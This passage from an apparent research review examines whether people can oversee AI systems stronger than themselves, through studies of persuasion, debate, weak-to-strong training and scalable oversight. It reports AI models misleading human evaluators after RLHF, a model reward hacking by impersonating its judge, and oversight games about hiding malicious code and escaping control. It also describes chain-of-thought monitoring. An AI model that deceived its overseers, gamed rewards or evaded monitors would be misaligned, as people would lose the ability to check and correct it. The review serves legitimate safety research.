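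The researchers represented a concept as a pattern of activity in AlphaZero's neural network, and searched for the simplest patterns that fitted the plans AlphaZero followed over several moves. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to advance a pawn, and then moved it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. White could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid, and still have the better position.

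In the study, each grandmaster first solved 12 or 16 puzzles alone, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44, the last a gain of one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

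No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set or from practice at an unusual kind of puzzle. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up pieces for space, without learning the particular concepts. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. The lesson sometimes failed. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

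If the improvement is real, four players are enough to show that people can learn something from a much stronger system, but not how often this would work. All four were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had already removed any concept that another AI system could not learn. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the study supports this only for the concepts they selected. Their selection process would probably have excluded any concept that no human could form.

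The closest equivalent for the water-supply panel would be for leading epidemiologists to study the system's past forecasts and try to predict its next ones. If they improved, they might be able to explain part of the system's reasoning to the panel. They would learn more slowly than the grandmasters, because a chess puzzle takes minutes and an epidemic may take years.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

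Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they look right, this training may teach the chatbot to produce more such answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how well people could judge the output of small language models on two tasks. In the first, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run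 it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

The training increased the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. Evaluators also became worse at judging them:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
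|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance. They don't seem to have been careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

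The trained model invented statistics, picked out quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and argued more consistently than before. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on these models.

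In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study's code and found problems with the training. In the reading task, the code cut passages so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it had no basis for scoring correctness and could only reward arguments that sounded good. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

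Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with general chatbot ratings, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which had happened in the original set-up. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two kinds of training. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

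The table is still evidence of how easily a model's arguments can mislead people who have only a few minutes, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training produces such arguments. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. Together, the two papers suggest that the damage comes from a reward that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In this experiment, the developers could have avoided that by giving the reward model the full passage. People who rated a system's forecasts without being able to check them would be in much the same position as that reward model, but a longer passage would not help them.

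### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), about 1,200 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1, "definitely false", to 5, "definitely true". An AI system then gave a verdict of true or false on each statement, and participants could revise their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a short explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong. For the wrong verdicts, the researchers produced explanations by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete phrases such as "This is FALSE because…" after a true statement.

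A wrong verdict on a news headline, given without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This finding appears in the full title of the 2025 version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, although the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. The difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already thinks a headline is false has little reason to change her rating when an honest system agrees with her, but a deceptive explanation could move it further.

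People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Explanations of false headlines were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict, so people noticed some bad reasoning. But a capable system could easily avoid this mistake and argue validly from false premises that participants could not check.

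The study used only 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements, and the researchers filtered the explanations for quality. At least one trivia example in the paper seems to be wrong. The researchers count "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This doesn't affect the results for headlines, but it shows how much such experiments depend on the researchers having the right answers.

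### When explanations increase reliance

Even honest explanations may increase over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong, while also persuading people to follow more of its good advice. In an invented example, a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a doctor follows 70 percent of its right advice and 30 percent of its wrong advice. With explanations, she follows 90 percent and 60 percent. She now acts on 72 pieces of right advice instead of 56, and on 12 pieces of wrong advice instead of 6. The explanations help her patients overall only if a piece of wrong advice does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a piece of right advice does good. A study that only measures how often people follow advice therefore can't show whether explanations improve decisions.

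Research before 2025 found that explanations had mixed effects on people's reliance on AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews experiments in which explanations increased reliance on AI systems, including language models, while statements of uncertainty reduced it. Danry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and another study suggesting that people often don't think about an explanation unless something forces them to. The results may differ because an explanation helps when it makes a mistake easier to spot and the reader looks for one. Otherwise, it may only make the advice seem better supported.

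The 2025 review also reports that people notice inconsistency in a language model's answers more than they notice incorrectness, probably because anyone can see that two answers conflict, but spotting a consistent mistake requires knowledge of the subject. Noticing inconsistency would therefore be a poor safeguard for the panel, since a system far ahead of them in epidemiology could give consistent answers about a disease that was never going to arrive.

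Newer experiments measure over-reliance more directly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers during three tasks and measured how much of this misinformation ended up in participants' final work. Participants could have checked the answers with a search engine on the same screen, but may not have done so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that counts how often people use an AI system's predictions when shown evidence and explanations, and also records how willing they say they are to rely on it. The second measure matters because a panel member could sincerely say she doubts the system and still vote as it recommends.

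For many uses of language models, researchers don't have a clear way to score reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If someone accepts a treatment plan with four good steps and one bad one, scoring her decision as right or wrong doesn't show that she accepted both good and bad advice. The existing evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that AI systems should explain more, or less. A hospital or a city would have to test whether its own staff reject more bad advice when they see explanations.

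### Political persuasion and accuracy

The experiments so far mostly concern questions with known answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead studied what makes a chatbot persuasive on political issues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*). In their study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular view. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

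A conversation with GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. About 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the conversations remained a month later. The researchers then compared several possible sources of persuasive power:

- *Larger models:* ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- *Later training:* two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
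- *Personal information:* telling the model about the participant added only about 0.4 points on average.
- *Instructions:* telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

These results suggest that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Differences in the number of checkable claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness among the experimental conditions. Appeals to moral values and a method that political canvassers use were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Persuasion through information might seem reassuring if people were responding to facts.

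Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose, however. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings broadly agreed with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the 466,769 claims as accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

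The false claims may have been a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the reason the models were persuasive. The researchers tested this by telling one model to fabricate information. This did not make it significantly more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A comparison of all the conditions provides better evidence. Among conditions with similar numbers of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

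### Debate champions, canvassers and real donations

In most earlier comparisons, AI systems competed with ordinary people who had little reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents. The paper, which first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human or AI. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, while a control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

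The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from an online tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | Further shift caused by AI (points) |
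|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters received eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the system would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards but were not significantly more persuasive. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

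The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the systems' greater output explains most of their lead, but the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

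The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. People who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6. The experiment is also weak evidence about larger gifts, since people may be far more careful with £1,000 than with £1.

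Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same political issues again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment also had a new £1 to give away, and neither the AI nor the human conversations detectably affected how much they gave.

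This fading matters less for decisions people make only once. The charity kept the first donations even though the effect had faded by the second. If the panel voted for the compound a day after a persuasive conversation, the city might add it to the water long before the members changed their minds.

The three experiments on political views gave similar results with different persuaders, and the researchers have released their data and code. But one team designed and ran all three, and it has withheld most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive systems. Outsiders can recheck the statistics but not most of the fact-checking. The results also come from typed conversations between strangers. An AI system might have less of an advantage over a trusted family doctor or someone speaking in person, and experienced negotiators and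 politicians might do better than debaters. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so people could not use prepared answers as a campaign team could.

### Being moved by evidence or regardless of truth

A large change in someone's opinion doesn't show that an AI system manipulated her, because she may have learned something. People in the 2026 experiments said they learned more from unrestricted AI systems than from those limited to human speed. But they were about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. They were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

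In both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims gave a persuader no special advantage but also hardly made it less persuasive. Rewarding a system only for changing minds would therefore give it no incentive to leave them out. The listeners' lack of resistance is unsurprising, since a person who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check many of them.

To tell whether people respond to truth, researchers have to vary whether the system argues for a true claim while keeping its effort to persuade the same. For example, a system could argue for the correct answer to half of the participants and for the wrong answer to the rest. If both groups move equally far towards the answer they hear argued, the truth has made no difference. If the group that hears the case for the correct answer moves much further, people are responding at least partly to evidence, though they may also be responding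 to the system's style.

Danry and colleagues come closest to this design, because they randomly mixed honest and deceptive feedback and knew which statements were true. Wen and colleagues also knew the right answers and could count how often people approved wrong ones. The political experiments can't provide the same test, because questions about taxation or immigration have no agreed correct answer. They can only show whether the supporting claims were accurate, and a person may reasonably change her view because of ten true claims even if two others are false.

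The grandmasters' improvement has a different weakness, because they scored points for agreeing with AlphaZero and would also have improved by learning to copy its mistakes. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well. For a system without such a record, researchers could also teach experts ideas from a deliberately weakened version. If the experts learned the bad ideas as readily as the good ones, their sense of understanding would be little evidence that the ideas were good.

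The difference affects how much outsiders can learn from people's approval. Wen and colleagues found that training increased evaluators' approval of faulty programs from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. If half of a model's programs worked, and evaluators approved 80 percent of the working ones both before and after training, the chance that an approved program works would fall from about 73 to 63 percent, even though evaluators would approve more programs overall. Residents who trust the panel's vote face the same problem, because they learn less from a yes vote if the system has become better at getting bad proposals approved.

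### What might carry over to more capable systems

None of these experiments involved an explainer far ahead of humans in every field. AlphaZero was ahead only in chess. Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues used small models that were often wrong. The chatbots in the 2026 experiments could persuade people in text better than experts could, but people could have looked up most of the policies discussed.

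Some findings probably also apply to more capable systems, because people would still read slowly, have little time and be unable to recognise a false claim about something they don't know. A more capable system could make its false claims more consistent and choose ones that were harder to check. Writing longer messages might soon stop helping it, because people can only read so much. People in these experiments could have caught many of the errors with more time or a search engine, but neither would be enough if no human could follow the system's reasoning.

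There is less reason to expect persuasion to grow without limit. The 2025 study predicts that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest one tested would gain only about 3 points, although new training methods could add more. In the 2026 experiments, about half of the people who initially opposed the proposal still did not support it afterwards, even with the most persuasive systems. These findings don't rule out a much more persuasive system, but a smooth increase in computing power alone would not produce one that could convince anyone of anything.

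Most participants in these experiments judged a claim alone, within minutes and with little at stake. The panel could take several weeks, ask its own staff to investigate and hear from members who disagreed. That might help it catch errors, but an AI system could also persuade one respected member who then convinced the others. The experiments tested only individuals, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

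Experiments of this kind also can't directly test claims that no human can check, because researchers need to know which answers are wrong to count how often people accept them. Researchers could use forecasts and wait for the outcomes, which would suit the water-supply case but might take years. A faster approach is to use judges who have less information or expertise than the researchers, and treat that difference as a stand-in for the gap between people and a more capable system.

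## Experiments on overseeing stronger systems

Researchers test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system by imitating the capability gap on a smaller scale, with questions whose answers they already know. They hide information from the judge, use a weaker AI model as the judge, or recruit people who know little about the subject.

### Imitating a capability gap

When researchers hide information from the judge, the debaters can read a text that she can't. She would understand the text if she could read it, and one well-chosen quotation may settle the question. The water-supply panel is in nearly the opposite position, because more data would not help it. Hiding a text therefore simulates opacity better than incomprehensibility.

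Using a weaker AI as the judge comes closer to reproducing a gap in understanding, because the judge may fail to follow a step even when it has all the relevant information. But the two models usually have similar designs and training data, so the judge probably shares most of the stronger model's concepts and may share its blind spots.

Non-experts resemble the panel most, but they could usually learn what they lack with enough study, and there are experts who can grade their answers.

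In all of these experiments, some human can check whether the stronger system's answers are correct. A method that works under these conditions might still fail when nobody can check. A failed experiment isn't decisive either, because debaters who argue badly can make debate look less effective than it is.

### Debates about a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes debates held at New York University about science fiction stories. Twelve of the 19 participants were members of the university's debate team. Two debaters read a story and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. She could ask questions, but each extra round lowered her score, so she had a reason to stop before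 the debaters revealed the whole story.

The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends a randomly chosen answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater would do less often. In 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more successfully. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate's advantage to grow as the experts become more skilled. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, and they suspect this was because the model was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

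In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters of different strengths. They made some debaters more persuasive by methods such as generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. With debate, stronger AI judges were right 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for an expert judge.

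Persuaders faced hardly any penalty for false claims in the experiments on political persuasion. In these debates, each debater probably had a reason to be accurate because the opponent could quote the text. The panel's system would face no such constraint if nobody could produce a short piece of evidence that a forecast was false.

### Debates where the judge can see everything

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, not from checking it better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found something similar in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), where weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. Debate's advantage over consultancy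 was smaller there than in the experiments with hidden texts. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is therefore right only half the time, whereas a judge who always agrees with a real adviser who is right 90 percent of the time is right 90 percent of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human judges in scalable oversight, notes that other researchers have criticised this baseline. Elasky and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each model defend the answer it reached.

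In one experiment, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, acting as judge, saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For the other two pairs, it made no difference. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

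Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense, and it is worrying for the panel. A capable critic would probably be better than the panel's members at spotting a bad forecast, but checking the critic's claims is harder. A judge who hears that a certain input breaks a program can work through that input. If the critic objects to step 400,000 of an epidemic model, the panel may have to take the objection on trust.

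Human judges have done better with debate in two recent experiments. In one of them, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy. People with mainstream views were especially vulnerable to a consultant who argued against their existing beliefs, and their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent.

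Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One was mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant or took part in group discussions. The researchers also tested AI judges on the same claims:

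| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-experts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for the humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the AI judges already knew the subject well, so debate could help them less. Gemma, a small model, lost so much accuracy that it did no better than guessing.

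The human result is encouraging but uncertain. The people who read debates started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may reflect an unlucky start. The consultancy group fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which left the debate group about nine points ahead at the end. With only about 100 people in each of the five conditions, that gap could be due to chance.

Combining several people's verdicts after a debate helped more. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. People who discussed the question after reading the debate went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, so discussion did not help. On this evidence, the panel should probably record its members' votes before they discuss the question.

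AI judges that discussed a debate tended to join the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5 percent of the time and wrong answers only 8.6 percent. In panels that mixed models, they abandoned correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 percent. This supports Goldman's warning about agreement among experts who are not independent.

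### Training a model through debate

All these experiments tested debate between finished models, but debate's inventors meant it mainly as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on hard competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. In RLAIF, an AI model rather than a person rates the answers. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

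When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the judge with authoritative language and text that impersonated the judge. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. A model that the researchers rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap:

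(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The stability matters more than the extra two points. If developers don't know the right answers, they can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained through debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment that year, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

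Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. A truthful critic might have the same trouble with a panel that couldn't follow its objections.

The judge in this experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it was far better placed to judge than the panel. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words, letting the model reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they didn't train their debaters. Further rounds may therefore help mainly during training, or mainly when the judge is very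 weak.

### Learning from weaker supervisors

Some researchers hope that a strong model can learn to do a task correctly from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger model might simply copy the weaker model's errors. But it may already be able to do the task, in which case imperfect labels might be enough to indicate which task people want.

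Researchers measure success by comparing a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels with the same model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the strong model trained on its labels is right 75 percent of the time, and the same model trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time, then the strong model has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 75 percent, of the gap. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to keep its confident answers that conflicted with the labels.

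This suggests that a supervisor's ability does not necessarily limit the system it trains. However, GPT-4 had learned from human writing that contained good answers to questions like these, and nobody has written good answers to questions that no human can solve. A much stronger model might also easily predict its supervisors' mistakes and learn to repeat them, as the "human simulator" does in the example of the diamond and the cameras. Weak-to-strong training also does not help people check a particular answer. If the city trained its system this way, the panel would still need other evidence that the training had worked.

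In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's answers easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions of school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, learned two roles. In the helpful role, it wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the other, it wrote wrong ones to fool the verifier. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at checking solutions written in the helpful role.

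A model trained to satisfy the verifier wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Yampolskiy expected this kind of trade-off when he warned that a system limited to explainable decisions would pass over better ones. The loss may be acceptable here, because a correct solution is of limited use to someone who can't tell it from a wrong one. But every solution was short enough for people to follow, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance would be lost when the best answer has no short explanation. Elasky and colleagues also point out that the method aims to make reasoning legible, which is not the same as making the conclusion true.

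### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight gets harder as the gap grows. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They then rated every model in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

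1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

A gap in general ability doesn't translate directly into a gap at a particular game. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and measured how skill in each role of a game changed with that rating. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. When the task was hiding malicious code in a program, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, mainly because they more often wrote an attack that worked, not because they hid it better.

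Engels and colleagues also studied *nested* oversight, in which people trust one model to supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose that the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, that general ability converts point for point into skill at the game, and that an overseer would have a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Direct supervision then succeeds half the time. Adding an intermediate model halfway between them raises the overall success rate to 58 percent, with each step succeeding 76 percent of the time. But if the game gives the overseer no advantage, adding the intermediate model lowers the overall success rate from 9 percent to 6 percent, because each step succeeds only 24 percent of the time.

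Using the best number of steps for each of their games, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in a game of Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

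Debate's far higher success rate is hard to compare directly with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 percent of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

These figures don't predict how often people would lose control of a real system, because the researchers instructed the models to deceive, the games were simple, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. In practice, a model and its successor may miss the same flaw if they learned from similar data. Still, the calculation shows why a small failure rate isn't reassuring when oversight is repeated many times. If each round had a 1 percent chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of avoiding failure would drop to about half after 69 rounds.

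### Checking automated alignment research

AI companies may soon depend on something like nested oversight. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's most urgent aim is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while finding ways to keep people involved. People would then have to judge safety research done by systems that might understand the subject better than they do.

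People could check some of this research by its results. If an automated researcher proposed a new way to detect lies, they could train a model to lie about known facts and see whether the method caught it. They could not run that test on a model more capable than any that exists, where they would need the method most. The automated researcher might also learn to score well on the test without solving the problem, much as the mathematics model learned to impress its judge. Pachocki notes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Automated alignment research could therefore advance quickly on problems that can be scored, and much more slowly on finding out whether the scores measure what they are meant to.

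Other AI systems could review the work, but copies of one model tend to share mistakes. Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels suggest that discussion among copies can also make errors harder to correct. Reviewers from different developers would be safer, though people would still have to establish that at least some were reliable. Human researchers could rerun the most important experiments and ask for formal proofs where the claims were precise enough. For the rest, they would rely on a track record that began with easier problems.

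### Reading a model's reasoning

Recent models often need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and chain-of-thought monitoring searches that text for signs of misconduct. If developers reward only the outcome and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, recommends more research on this method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour.

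A weaker model can monitor a stronger one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini while it worked on programming tasks. They report that reading the reasoning can catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching only actions and answers.

For the water-supply panel, a monitor might reveal that the system chose a sewer test because the test would win approval. It would be much less useful for catching an honest mistake in a forecast, because the system's written reasoning would show no bad intent.

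In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* presented 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some evaluations changed one detail of a task, such as adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the model's behaviour. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions and tested whether the monitor could identify which one the model had used. A third group tested whether the monitor could predict something researchers could measure independently, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

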